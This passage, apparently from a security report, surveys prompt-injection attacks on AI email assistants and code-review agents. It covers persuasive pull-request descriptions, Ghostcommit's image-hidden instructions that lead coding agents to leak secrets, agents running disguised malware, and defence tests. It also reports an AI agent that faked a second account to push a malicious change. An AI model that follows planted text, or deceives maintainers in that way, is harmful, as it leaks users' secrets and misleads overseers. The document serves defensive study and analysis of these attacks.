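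Mentioning consequences had a larger effect. With a neutral prompt, four of the models detected on average 91% of vulnerabilities with a recognisable pattern and 79% of those that require reasoning about the program's behaviour. Adding a reminder that correctly identifying safe code prevents delays reduced detection in C and C++ by an average of 25 percentage points across all eight models. False alarms rose and fell almost exactly with detections, by about one point for each point, which fits the pattern in the table above.

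The researchers then combined these cues in a simulated review tool. The forged pull request carried a well-known maintainer's name, a list of security checks it had supposedly passed, and the remark about delays. In the worst case, a model no longer detected 97% of the vulnerabilities it had found without the forged details.

The attack also assumes that the attacker has commit access and that nobody verifies who wrote the commit. Git lets people enter any name as a commit's author, but GitHub separately records which account opened the pull request. A review tool that gave the model only the account name would keep the false author out of the prompt, but not the false test results.

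A made-up claim of approval can work even without a famous name. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) reversed 150 real security fixes to bring back the old vulnerabilities, and wrote 15 different pull request descriptions for each. Eight agents then reviewed 1,062 of the resulting pull requests. The agents could search the repository and read its files, and an approval merged the change.

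Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected roughly 70% or more of the changes under every description. The five weaker agents (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Grok Code Fast) typically rejected fewer than 40% when the description claimed that the team had already approved the change or that another program required it. Urgent appeals had uneven effects. Grok Code Fast rejected 10% of the changes that came with one, while DeepSeek V4-Flash rejected 80%.

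The agents often checked claims such as "adds tests" against the list of edited files, but they had no comparable way to check a decision supposedly made elsewhere. GLM-5 rejected one change for "removing critical security features under false pretenses", then approved the same code when the description cited an earlier approval. Of the changes it passed because of an invented approval, it rejected more than 80% under other descriptions. Ordinary software could help by looking up whether a cited approval exists.

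The benchmark has no plainly described versions of the pull requests for comparison, so these percentages don't measure how much framing lowers detection. Melo and colleagues also kept only the pull requests that Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-nano had wrongly approved in a first round. Both models are among the eight agents, so their scores are low partly because of this selection. The agents' instructions did not mention security, and a project that asks for a security review might get better results.

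### Rewriting the description until it passes

Alexopoulos and colleagues then attacked two review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, as real projects configure them. They ran Claude Code locally with each project's own review prompt, and set up CodeRabbit, a commercial review service, on private copies of the repositories. They reintroduced 33 old vulnerabilities from 20 projects. Claude Code reviewed 17 of the vulnerabilities and CodeRabbit reviewed the other 16.

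The researchers first tried simple claims, such as that an expert had written the code or that the change improved security. In 264 tests, these claims turned only one rejection into an approval, and that approval did not recur when they repeated the review. Some claims backfired. Claude Code approved one change with a plain description but rejected it when the change was described as adding a protection that it actually removed. In another review, Claude Code remarked that security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments.

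The second method used a language model to write a detailed technical argument for each change. If the reviewer rejected the pull request, the model revised the description to answer the objections, up to ten times. The model could also add comments to the code.

| Text accompanying the change | Approved by Claude Code | Approved by CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the names of the changed files | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |
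| First persuasive version | 8 of 17 | 7 of 16 |
| After up to ten revisions | 17 of 17 | 15 of 16 |
| Successful changes with the persuasive text removed | 1 of 17 | 3 of 15 |

The last row is strong evidence that the text caused the approvals, because the only four changes that still passed had also passed with a plain description. Three of those four passed CodeRabbit's review because of a bug in its software. Of the 29 changes that the tools rejected with a plain description, 28 eventually passed.

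One change's description included a false mathematical proof that an attacker could not bypass the project's access rules, and Claude Code rated the change's security "10/10". A simpler trick worked on CodeRabbit, which searched the code for a function that makes user input safe. The attacker had put the function's name in a comment, and CodeRabbit dropped its objection when it found the name there, although the program never used the function. The one attack that failed would have restored a function well known to be dangerous, which CodeRabbit flagged every time.

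The danger depends on whether the attacker can test the attack beforehand. An attacker with one try would have succeeded a little under half the time. But workflow files on public projects usually show how the reviewer is configured, anyone can open a CodeRabbit account, and each attempt cost less than $2. An attacker can therefore test different versions privately and submit only one that passed. That version would not always pass again, since 76% of repeat reviews by Claude Code and 66% by CodeRabbit gave the same approval.

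### Ghostcommit and the image that reviewers skipped

An attack can pass AI review without persuading the reviewer if the reviewer never reads the harmful part. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes a July 2026 demonstration by the academic ASSET Research Group. The researchers wanted AI reviewers to pass a pull request that would later make a coding agent leak a project's secrets.

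The first Ghostcommit attempt used an explicit instruction in ordinary text. Cyber Security News reports in *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents* that CodeRabbit and Bugbot, the review tool of the code editor Cursor, both flagged the instruction as high severity.

The researchers then split the payload in two. They put the visible half in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, where it directed agents to derive a value for the build from an image in the project's documentation. They put the rest of the instructions in the image, directing the agent to .env, a file where developers often keep passwords and keys. The pull request also included a fake incident report and a 50-line program that seemed to explain why the project needed the value.

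Hyrax (2026), a company blog, explains that CodeRabbit's default settings exclude image files from review. Bugbot reported no problems either. Both tools even passed a test image in which the researchers had written "malicious prompt injection" and an undisguised instruction to read the .env file. This suggests that the image's contents did not affect the result, so a model that was better at recognising malicious instructions would not have helped unless the tool also gave it the image.

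The secrets leaked only after the review and merge, when a developer gave a coding agent an ordinary task. The agent read AGENTS.md, opened the image, read the secrets and wrote them into the project's code as a list of numbers. In one run, Cursor with a Claude Sonnet model encoded the whole .env file as 311 numbers on the first try. Once the developer published that commit, the attacker could convert the numbers back to text. Secret scanners would have missed the keys because they were encoded as numbers.

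The outcome varied with the software around the model. Malwarebytes reports that the same model leaked the secrets in some coding tools and refused in Claude Code. A project can't assume that all its contributors use a tool that refuses.

*GitInject* (2026) examines the method that hackerbot-claw tried with CLAUDE.md. The method doesn't require a merge, because the agent loads the contributor's file during the review. A search in September 2026 found about 30,300 GitHub workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code action, although many may not load files this way.

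Ghostcommit needs someone to merge the pull request. In the ASSET researchers' survey, 73% of merged pull requests had no substantive review. Such a figure depends heavily on which projects a survey covers and what it counts as substantive. *13% of PRs are merged without review*, by the code-review software vendor Graphite, uses a narrower measure and finds a much smaller problem. It counts pull requests merged by active developers since 2023 with no review at all. The median developer merged only 0.6% of pull requests this way, and 15% of developers accounted for 83% of the total. Graphite would presumably count a quick approval without comments as a review, but it might not count as a substantive one.

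Neither percentage measures how likely Ghostcommit would be to succeed. Maintainers may skip review for their own routine changes but read a stranger's pull request carefully, though even a careful reader might not open an image in the documentation folder.

### Friendly Fire: a security check that runs the malware

If an agent wrongly approves malicious code, someone else still has time to notice the problem before the code runs, unless the agent runs it during the review. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published Friendly Fire, a demonstration of an agent running malicious code during its review. The Hacker News (2026) names the researchers as Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf.

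Researchers added a malicious program, disguised as a security checker, to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up geographical locations. They then asked Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex to perform security testing on the library. Both agents ran in modes that let an AI classifier approve commands so the user doesn't have to confirm each one. The attack worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

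The library's README file recommended a short script for finding security problems. The script called some well-known checking tools and also started the malicious program. The researchers expected Claude Code to inspect the program first, so they supplied harmless code, presented it as the program's source, and copied some recognisable text from it into the program. The agent read the README, inspected the files, judged the script safe and useful for the task, and ran it, which gave the attacker's code access to the machine.

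The README's advice was the kind that many projects give contributors, which probably mattered. The institute contrasts it with a real case from May 2026, when the maintainer of the Java testing tool jqwik added an instruction telling coding agents to delete jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected that instruction and stopped, but other agents did not. Friendly Fire's script, by contrast, seemed to help with the user's task.

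The models sometimes ran the program even after noticing something suspicious. In some of these runs, Claude Sonnet 5 had noticed that the added files did not belong to the original library, and in others Claude Opus 4.8 had noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code. The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injection, and neither found any.

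The institute reports that the attack succeeded "numerous times" but gives no success rate. The attack used a modified copy of geopy, so it did not compromise the real library, and the demonstration stopped once the program ran. The researchers did not try to break out of a sandbox or take over other machines.

The institute concludes that developers can't fix the weakness in the model itself and that organisations should not let agents that can run arbitrary code process untrusted material. The demonstration supports that advice for agents running on a machine where malware could do harm. An agent that could read the library but not run programs might have wrongly declared it safe, but it would not have started the malware. The demonstration is weaker evidence for the institute's broader argument against rapidly adopting AI for cyber defence, because it doesn't compare the harm from such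 attacks with the number of vulnerabilities the agents find.

Anthropic and OpenAI do not treat this kind of attack as a security flaw under their disclosure policies. The institute informed both companies anyway.

### An agent that approves another agent's commands

PromptArmor, a company that monitors the risks of AI products, tested the Codex mode in which a second agent decides whether the first may run a command outside its sandbox. Its *Codex 'Auto-review' Agent Runs Malware* describes a failure by the second agent, whose only job was to check commands.

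A user asked Codex for help sorting a project's GitHub issues. An outsider had written one of the issues and hidden an HTML comment in it with an instruction to install a software package. Codex asked for permission to install the package, and the approving agent granted it. The package then ran a script with all the user's privileges. The payload resembled the one used against Cline, but here the command had to pass a separate check meant to stop dangerous actions.

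Two checks are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. If the first agent follows a payload with probability *a* and the second approves the resulting command with probability *b*, the attack succeeds with probability *a* × *b*. Even if *b* is small for dangerous commands in general, the attacker needs the second check to fail for only one command, and can choose one that looks like a normal part of software work. The payload that works on the first agent may then also raise *b*. PromptArmor gives no success rate for its test, so we can't tell how large *b* was.

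PromptArmor doesn't call this a vulnerability, because users choose to delegate the decision and the vendors warn them about the risk. OpenAI's documentation describes the feature as "not a deterministic security guarantee". Anthropic warns that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode may allow some risky actions. The test is still useful because a user could reasonably expect an approval agent to object when a request to sort issues leads to installing an unknown package.

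### Real merges and human approval

No published investigation appears to have traced a real malicious merge to a deceived AI reviewer. The attacker who released the altered version of Cline used a stolen publishing token, so nobody had to approve a change. The successful attacks in the hackerbot-claw campaign exploited ordinary workflow flaws.

The closest known incident targeted a person. Willison quotes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute about an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, that was trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The agent created a GitHub account and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept a malicious pull request. It also created a second account to pose as another person and endorse the change, the same tactic of invented approval used in the laboratory studies.

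The lack of a confirmed case is only moderate evidence that such merges are rare. An approval from a deceived reviewer looks ordinary, and a reintroduced vulnerability can look like an honest mistake. To confirm a case, an investigator would need to find the vulnerability, recover the review, and show that the maintainer relied on it.

Code hosts let projects require a person's approval before a merge. This helps most when the person reads the code and not just the AI's verdict. Someone who reads one of the reversed fixes can see that it removes a security check, however good the description is. Alexopoulos and colleagues expect that their generated descriptions would make people suspicious, but they did not test this. People have also approved bad code without any AI involved, as when University of Minnesota researchers got some deliberately flawed patches past Linux kernel reviewers in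 an experiment.

To catch Ghostcommit, a careful human reviewer would have to open the image or ask why a build depends on a picture. An approval based on CodeRabbit's clean report would add almost no protection, because CodeRabbit had not checked the image either.

In Friendly Fire and PromptArmor's test, a person would have had to be asked for approval before the agent ran the command, because a required approval at the merge would have come too late. This might well have worked in PromptArmor's test, because the user had only asked for help with issues and would have had good reason to question a request to install an unfamiliar package. Administrators can turn off automatic approval in Codex and Claude Code.

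It would probably have been less effective against Friendly Fire, where the user had asked for security testing and the agent was going to run what looked like a security script. The AI Now Institute also argues that people who must confirm many commands stop reading them carefully. It cites research on automation bias, the tendency to trust machine recommendations too readily, but did not test how many users would have approved the script.

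## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The attacks on Gmail summaries, Copilot, GitHub workflows and AI reviewers had different victims and different effects, but they followed the same sequence:

1. An outsider writes text where the product will read it, such as in an email, an issue or a pull request.
2. An event, such as a user's question or a workflow's trigger, brings that text into the model's prompt.
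3. The model treats some of the text as an instruction.
4. The product has something the outsider lacks, such as private files, a key or a trusted place on the user's screen.
5. The model uses it for the outsider, and the result is a leak, a change or a misled person.

Microsoft describes much the same pattern in GitHub workflows from several vendors. Guan, who demonstrated the Comment and Control key thefts, expects it to recur in email agents, Slack bots and deployment tools. SecurityWeek quotes Guan: "The injection surface changes, but the pattern is the same." The email cases show the same pattern.

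Some cases fit the third step only loosely, though the other four steps are the same. Forcepoint's forged email thread and many of the persuasive pull request descriptions contained false claims but no instructions, so the model treated the outsider's text as evidence.

Many attackers hid their text, though the sequence doesn't require it. The instruction to Cline's agent was in an issue title that anyone could read, and Guan's payloads for the Claude and Gemini agents were in visible titles and comments. Those workflows started automatically, so it hardly mattered if someone noticed the text a few minutes later. Hiding the text matters more when a person has to act on the item first. For example, a project member had to assign Guan's other issue to GitHub Copilot Agent, and probably would not have done so after reading the payload.

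### The cases side by side

| Case | Where the outsider writes | What makes the model read it | What the text leads the model to do | What the outsider lacks | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Gmail | Email | User asks for a summary | Add a false security alert | A place in Google's panel | Misled reader | Demonstration |
| Copilot summaries | Email | User asks for a summary | Add a false alert with a link | A place in Microsoft's panel, Teams messages | Misled reader, sometimes a leak | Demonstration |
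| Forcepoint's invoices | Email | Summariser runs | Report a false amount and date | The summary's credibility | Misled reader | Laboratory test |
| Barracuda's phishing campaign | Email | User consults an assistant | Present the email as legitimate or urgent | The assistant's credibility | Unknown | Real attack |
| Sublime's invoice campaign | Email | Assistant processes the mailbox | Forward the invoice to accounts payable | The controller's mailbox | No known payment | Real attack |
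| EchoLeak | Email | Employee asks a related question | Put data in an image's address | Company mail and files | Leak | Demonstration |
| ShadowLeak | Email | User asks for research on the mailbox | Open an address containing data | The mailbox | Leak | Demonstration |
| ZombieAgent | Email or shared file | User asks about mail, or sends any message once the memory is altered | Open prepared addresses that spell out data | The mailbox and chats | Leak | Demonstration |
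| SearchLeak | Link to Copilot's search page | Victim clicks the link | Put data in an image's address | Company mail and files | Leak | Demonstration |
| ReLeak | Email | Employee asks an ordinary question | Send data through an image, a file or code | Company mail and files | Leak | Demonstration |
| GitLab Duo | Merge request, comment or code | Developer asks a question | Put private code in an image's address | Private projects | Leak | Demonstration |
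| CamoLeak | Pull request description | Developer asks a question | Spell out private text as a row of images | Private repositories | Leak | Demonstration |
| RoguePilot | Issue | Developer opens a workspace from it | Send out the workspace's token | Write access | Leak that allows a takeover | Demonstration |
| PromptPwnd | Issue | Workflow starts | Publish keys in the issue | The project's keys | Leak | Demonstration |
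| Comment and Control, Claude and Gemini | Pull request title, issue or comment | Workflow starts | Publish keys in a comment | The project's keys | Leak | Demonstration |
| Comment and Control, Copilot | Issue | Project member assigns it | Commit encoded credentials | The project's keys | Leak | Demonstration |
| Claude Code's GitHub action | Issue or comment | Workflow starts | Reveal credentials | Keys, write access | Leak, in one flaw enough to change code | Demonstration |
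| Cline | Issue title | Workflow starts | Install a package | Code execution in a main-branch workflow | Unauthorised release | Real attack, probably through the injection |
| hackerbot-claw's injections | Issues, a replaced instruction file | Workflow starts | Add labels, edit files, declare approval | The project's permissions | None, because Claude refused | Real attack |
| Persuaded reviewers | Pull request description, code comments | Review begins | Pass a vulnerable change | The reviewer's approval | Misled maintainer or bad merge | Laboratory test |
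| Ghostcommit | Instruction file and image | Developer gives a coding agent a task after the merge | Write secrets into the code | The developer's secrets | Leak | Demonstration |
| Friendly Fire | README file and scripts | User asks for security testing | Run a malicious program | The user's computer | Malicious code runs | Demonstration |
| Codex's approving agent | Issue | User asks for help sorting issues | Install a package | The user's privileges | Malicious code runs | Demonstration |

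News coverage does not always make clear whether an attack was used against victims or only demonstrated by researchers. Cato's researchers built the ReLeak attacks as demonstrations, but the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a campaign that "looks to steal data from victims". Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, but they mean that it worked on a commercial product.

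Four rows describe real attacks, and only the attacker in the Cline case is known to have achieved anything. Most of the researchers' email demonstrations used the assistant to take data out of a mailbox, but neither real email campaign did. The criminals wanted a payment or a password, and used the assistant to make an ordinary fraud more convincing. Incentives may explain the difference, since vendors pay researchers for reporting data leaks, while fraudsters already know how to profit from a false invoice. However, the sample is only two campaigns, both published by companies that sell email security.

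### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the oldest explanation of such attacks. It describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write to the directory containing the billing file because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and when a user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

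Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the output was originally correct, and became dangerous only when someone gave the compiler permission to write to the directory containing the billing file. Adding a check for the billing file's name would have protected only that file. As Tymshare added exceptions, its rule for opening a file grew to fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy concluded that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own special permission, and could not specify which one to use.

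Many agents became dangerous because of the permissions they were given. A workflow that sorts issues does little harm until a maintainer gives it shell access and a key, as Cline's maintainers did. Ravia, writing about EchoLeak, similarly compares Copilot to a Unix program that runs with higher permissions than the person who started it.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user who wasn't allowed to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler. David C recommends a related principle, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent that followed this principle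 could not publish the project's key after reading a stranger's issue, because the stranger has no access to the key. The principle would limit Copilot's usefulness more, since an employee may want it to compare a supplier's email with an internal contract.

Capabilities are harder to apply to a language model than to Hardy's compiler. The compiler's programmers knew which lines of code wrote statistics and which wrote the user's output, so they could assign the right authority to each. When Copilot writes an image address, nothing in its answer shows whether the employee's question or the outsider's email prompted it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". The software around the model can still limit its authority, but it can't rely on the model to report whose request it is following.

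The confused deputy problem describes every row in which the model uses a permission that the attacker lacks. It also describes attacks that involve no model, such as the command that hackerbot-claw put in a filename at Datadog. It fits false summaries less well, because Gemini needed no special permission to write a false alert. Gemini gave the attacker credibility, which an operating system can't withhold as it can a permission. The same is true of a code-review agent that can only comment. An agent whose approval merges the change does have a permission the attacker lacks, so it is a deputy in Hardy's sense.

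### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) proposed a narrower test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, five days after Aim disclosed EchoLeak. He warned against combining three things in one system: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. In a system with all three, an attacker who controls the untrusted content can get the model to fetch the private data and send it out.

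Willison lists 17 products and features in which researchers had found this kind of leak since April 2023. He notes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the exfiltration route rather than preventing the injection. Vendors did the same in several later cases. GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat, and OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from opening most links that came from emails.

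Every leak in the table involves all three elements, although the exfiltration route was often hard to recognise. It could be an image, a comment, a link in a saved Word file or a download counter on a public website. Willison calls the ways a tool can communicate "almost limitless". A developer may therefore believe that an agent has only two of the elements when it has all three. Microsoft made this mistake with Copilot's code interpreter, whose sandbox was supposed to block all network traffic.

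Users can also assemble the combination themselves. Willison's example is GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. The server let a model read public issues and private repositories and create pull requests, so a single tool supplied all three elements. When the elements come from different companies' tools, no single vendor can fix the problem.

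The trifecta does not cover attacks that aim at something other than taking data. The false Gmail alert needed only untrusted content and a reader, and a persuaded reviewer of public code has nothing confidential to leak. Sublime's invoice was meant to reach the victim's own accounts department. *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes using planted text to get GitHub Copilot's coding agent to add a backdoor, a hidden way into the finished program. The researchers had Copilot download and run a script that installed the backdoor, so the model had little to do. They chose a backdoor likely to pass code review. The attack changed the project without stealing anything, although a backdoor can later be used for theft.

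The trifecta only partly describes the Cline attack. It fits the theft of the publishing token reasonably well, but the harm to users came from the release that the thief published with that token.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to attacks that change something. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
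- **C:** it can change state (alter something outside the conversation) or communicate externally.

Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these properties in a session. If a task requires all three, the agent needs supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or by "another reliable means of validation". Meta presents the rule as temporary, until research allows agents to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

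Meta gives the example of a hypothetical email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's private mail. The developer can guard against this by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, by keeping it away from real data, or by allowing it to send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because the trifecta covered only data theft. The cases outside the trifecta show how much more the rule covers.

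| Case | A: untrusted input | B: sensitive access | C: change or communication | Does the rule require supervision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alert in a Gmail summary | Yes | Not needed for the attack | No | No |
| Reviewer that only comments on public code | Yes | No | Yes, the comment | No |
| Reviewer whose approval merges the change | Yes | Yes, the project's main branch | Yes | Yes |
| Backdoor added by a coding agent | Yes | Yes, if the project counts as sensitive | Yes | Yes |
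| Invoice forwarded inside the company | Yes | Yes, the mailbox | Yes | Yes, unless the developer has limited C to trusted recipients |
| Security check that runs malware | Yes | Yes, the user's computer | Yes | Yes |

Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover false summaries, listing "misinformation in the agent's response" among the lower-consequence outcomes it leaves out. That ranking is reasonable for a wrong restaurant address, but harder to defend when the misinformation leads a reader to give an attacker their password or pay a false invoice. The rule is based on what the agent can do, while in these cases the victim carries out the harmful step.

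Under Meta's guidance, whether a code-review agent needs supervision depends on what it can do. An agent whose approval merges the change, as in the SEVRA-BENCH tests, would need supervision. An agent that can only comment is allowed to operate alone, even though its comment may lead a maintainer to merge the change. Requiring a person's approval helps less here than against data theft, because the attack misinforms the person who approves. Meta warns that people may confirm a request blindly, but a maintainer who carefully reads a detailed, false security review could still make the wrong decision.

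Supervision by a second model has the same problem. Meta is researching oversight agents that could perform the approval checks, but PromptArmor's test of Codex showed that planted text that misleads one agent can also get past a second.

Meta's diagram had marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe. Willison soon had second thoughts about this, arguing that the combination can do harm even without access to anything sensitive, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". In Meta's use of the terms, changing anything that matters would normally also count as access to a sensitive system, so much of the protection depends on how broadly a developer interprets "sensitive".

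The cases expose other places where a developer could apply the rule too narrowly:

- ZombieAgent stored the attacker's instructions in ChatGPT's memory. Counting properties one session at a time misses this unless the memory itself counts as untrusted input.
- Cline's issue-sorting workflow did not hold the publishing credentials, but it shared a cache with the workflow that did. The cache was a sensitive system, although it contained only copies of public packages.
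- Sublime's payload asked the assistant to forward the invoice to what looked like an address at the target company. An assistant that may write only to trusted recipients might have sent it.
- Ghostcommit's instructions came from a stranger but ended up in the project's own files after the merge, where a coding agent treated them as the maintainers' guidance.

Despite these gaps, Microsoft recommends the rule for AI workflows on GitHub. The rule is easier to apply to these workflows than to email assistants, because a maintainer can often remove a shell or a token from an agent that only needs to read and comment. An assistant that answers questions about a mailbox needs both untrusted mail and private mail, so its developer can restrict only the third property.

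### Mailboxes and repositories compared

The two families differ in what an attacker gains. Email assistants mainly expose information, which nobody can make secret again. Radware lists health data, legal strategy and details of business deals among the material ShadowLeak could have revealed. Code-review agents expose private code too, but their most valuable secrets are often keys. The owner can cancel a stolen key, so the loss is easier to repair if someone notices it in time. Until then, the thief can use the key to change the project or publish a release. The families also overlap. Users can connect ChatGPT to GitHub as well as to Gmail and Outlook, so the ZombieAgent attack on an email reader could have reached code, according to Radware.

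The sender of a malicious email usually has to wait for the user to use the assistant, unless it summarizes emails automatically. An outsider on GitHub can often start the agent themselves and retry at will. The GitLab Duo and CamoLeak attacks were more like the email cases in this respect, because a developer had to ask the assistant about the outsider's text.

An attacker can also learn more beforehand about a code-review agent on a public project than about an email assistant, because the project's workflow file shows what starts the agent, which tools it has and often its full prompt. Someone attacking an email assistant cannot see the victim's mailbox or company settings, and can only experiment on another account with the same product.

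Some assistants also reveal information about themselves. Radware's researchers asked ChatGPT which tools it had before they wrote the final ShadowLeak email. In August 2026, Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, another chain of flaws that made Copilot leak data, this time through malicious links and altered memory. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes how the Varonis researchers repeatedly questioned Copilot about itself. Keeping an assistant's configuration private therefore slows attackers down, but they may still learn its details by asking the assistant.

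Attacks on public projects are much easier for outsiders to investigate than attacks by email. Anyone can read the issues, comments and workflow logs, and Bargury recovered the deleted Cline issue from a public archive. An injected email exists only in the mailbox and in the provider's records. Its recipient may never open it, and in EchoLeak the payload kept the email out of Copilot's list of sources. So the published record probably understates attacks on email assistants more than attacks on code-review agents, although attackers also hide payloads on GitHub.

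Damage from a single email is usually limited to what one employee can read or do. Researchers have shown ways for an injection to spread from one assistant's user to another, but no known attack outside research has spread this way. A compromised software project can also harm its users, as happened with Cline, or other projects that run its code, as could have happened through the flaw RyotaK found in the Claude Code action.

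Fixes also reach users differently. Ravia believes that no setting available to customers could have prevented EchoLeak, but Microsoft could fix it for everyone on its own servers. Maintainers have more control over a code-review agent's triggers, tools and credentials, but that also means thousands of projects may each have to correct their own workflow or install a new version.

### Software flaws or a lasting weakness

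Researchers disagree about the root cause. In one view, these are ordinary security flaws in which developers let untrusted input reach something that acts on it. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* quotes the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly, who analyses the hackerbot-claw campaign this way, tracing a path from a source, where outside data enters a system, to a sink, where the system acts on it. For example, a branch name is a source, and the shell that executes it is a sink. The solution, in this view, is to find and block such paths, as developers learned to do with SQL injection.

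O'Reilly was discussing workflows in general and does not claim that developers can patch language models in the same way. But mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a blog post about Meta's rule, reports that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI still believed in late 2025 that prompt injection itself was fixable, without naming them.

Writing for the NCSC, David C argues that the weakness is likely to last, because a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far and has no equivalent of the parameterised query. He expects some risk to remain however good training and labelling become, and suggests that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate that risk.

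In a report reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), Guan similarly argues that injection "is not a bug", because titles, issues and comments are what the agent is supposed to read. A developer can keep a branch name out of a shell, but withholding a pull request's description from the agent reviewing it would defeat the purpose of the review. Guan compares the attacks to phishing, which still works after decades of filters and training because people's jobs require them to read messages from outsiders.

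Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", named it after SQL injection and writes that the two have the same underlying problem. David C calls the comparison dangerous because he thinks it leads developers to expect a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. But they agree that the problem comes from mixing trusted and untrusted text, and Willison also writes that nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection completely.

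Several cases support the ordinary-flaw view. hackerbot-claw's successful attacks exploited shell commands and unsafe triggers, while Claude refused its injections. The most severely rated flaw in Gemini CLI let commands run before the model had made any decision. A stranger's app could start Claude Code because of a mistaken exception in a permission check. Even EchoLeak relied on an incomplete link filter and a Microsoft server that would relay requests. Ravia describes it as a mixture of traditional vulnerabilities and prompt injection.

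The evidence that the weakness is lasting comes partly from what happened after vendors made repairs. Microsoft closed the routes EchoLeak used in 2025, but the researchers behind EchoLeak could still direct Copilot with ordinary-looking emails in 2026. After GitLab restricted the images and links in Duo's answers, rogerace showed that an invisible comment could still change a review. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google responded to Comment and Control by adding warnings to Gemini's prompt but left Gemini's tools unchanged. Anthropic blocked the one command in Guan's payload, and Guan thinks a revised payload would work against Claude, though he had not attempted a full bypass.

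False summaries and manipulated code reviews are better evidence, because these attacks can succeed without a separate software defect for a developer to patch, such as an image that leaks data or an unprotected key. The attack on Gemini required only that it summarise an email. In the tests by Alexopoulos and colleagues, Claude Code read the description and the code as intended, and its review was still swayed.

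Models may become harder to mislead than they were in these cases. David C's argument about tokens explains why no one can guarantee that a model will resist planted instructions, but not how often one will fail. Claude's refusals show that a model can recognise some planted instructions even though they arrive in the same stream of text as the genuine ones. People also receive instructions and information together, and can usually tell a colleague's request from a fraudster's.

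The two views mostly concern different steps of the sequence. The NCSC's explanation fits the third step, where the model follows an outsider's text, and the repeated attacks on patched products support it. The ordinary-flaw view explains much of what happens afterwards, when a relay, an exposed key or an overly powerful token lets the attack become a serious breach. Developers can fix those defects without waiting for a better model, although experience with SQL injection suggests that the fixes may be slow to arrive. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after researchers first described them, even though a complete remedy existed.

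## Which defences held, and how well they have been measured

Developers can try to stop an attack at any stage by cleaning the outsider's text, screening it, training the model to resist it, or limiting what the model can do after reading it. In published tests, screening and training stopped most attacks but often failed against attackers who kept revising their text. Limits enforced by ordinary software held up better, but they usually reduced the model's usefulness more.

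### Two tests with attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed list of old payloads. A low attack success rate on such a list is weak evidence that the defence will stop an attacker who studies it and keeps rewriting the payload. Two projects published in 2025 tested defences against attackers who could do this.

Microsoft ran a public contest against a simulated email assistant between December 2024 and April 2025. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 attempts. An attempt succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the participant's email, the defence missed it, and the assistant then sent a specified message to a specified address. At the hardest level, the message had to contain a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox. The organisers explained how the defences worked and gave feedback on every attempt,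 but kept the assistant's instructions and the exact name of its email tool secret.

In the main phase, fewer than 1% of about 371,000 attempts succeeded, but many teams eventually got through. The table shows the share of teams that beat each defence at the hardest level when the assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It counts only teams that tried that defence.

| Defence | How it works | Teams that beat it |
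|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (Microsoft's Prompt Shield) | A model trained to recognise injections labels the email | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | The prompt marks outside text and tells the model not to obey it | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker | A detector compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the email | 44.0% |
| LLM judge | Another language model decides whether the email contains an injection | 31.8% |
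| All of them together | An attack must get past every defence | 16.6% |

The other project, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), tried to break 12 published defences, including some meant to stop users from getting harmful answers out of a chatbot. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used automated attacks that generated candidate payloads, scored the results, kept the promising ones and revised them. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

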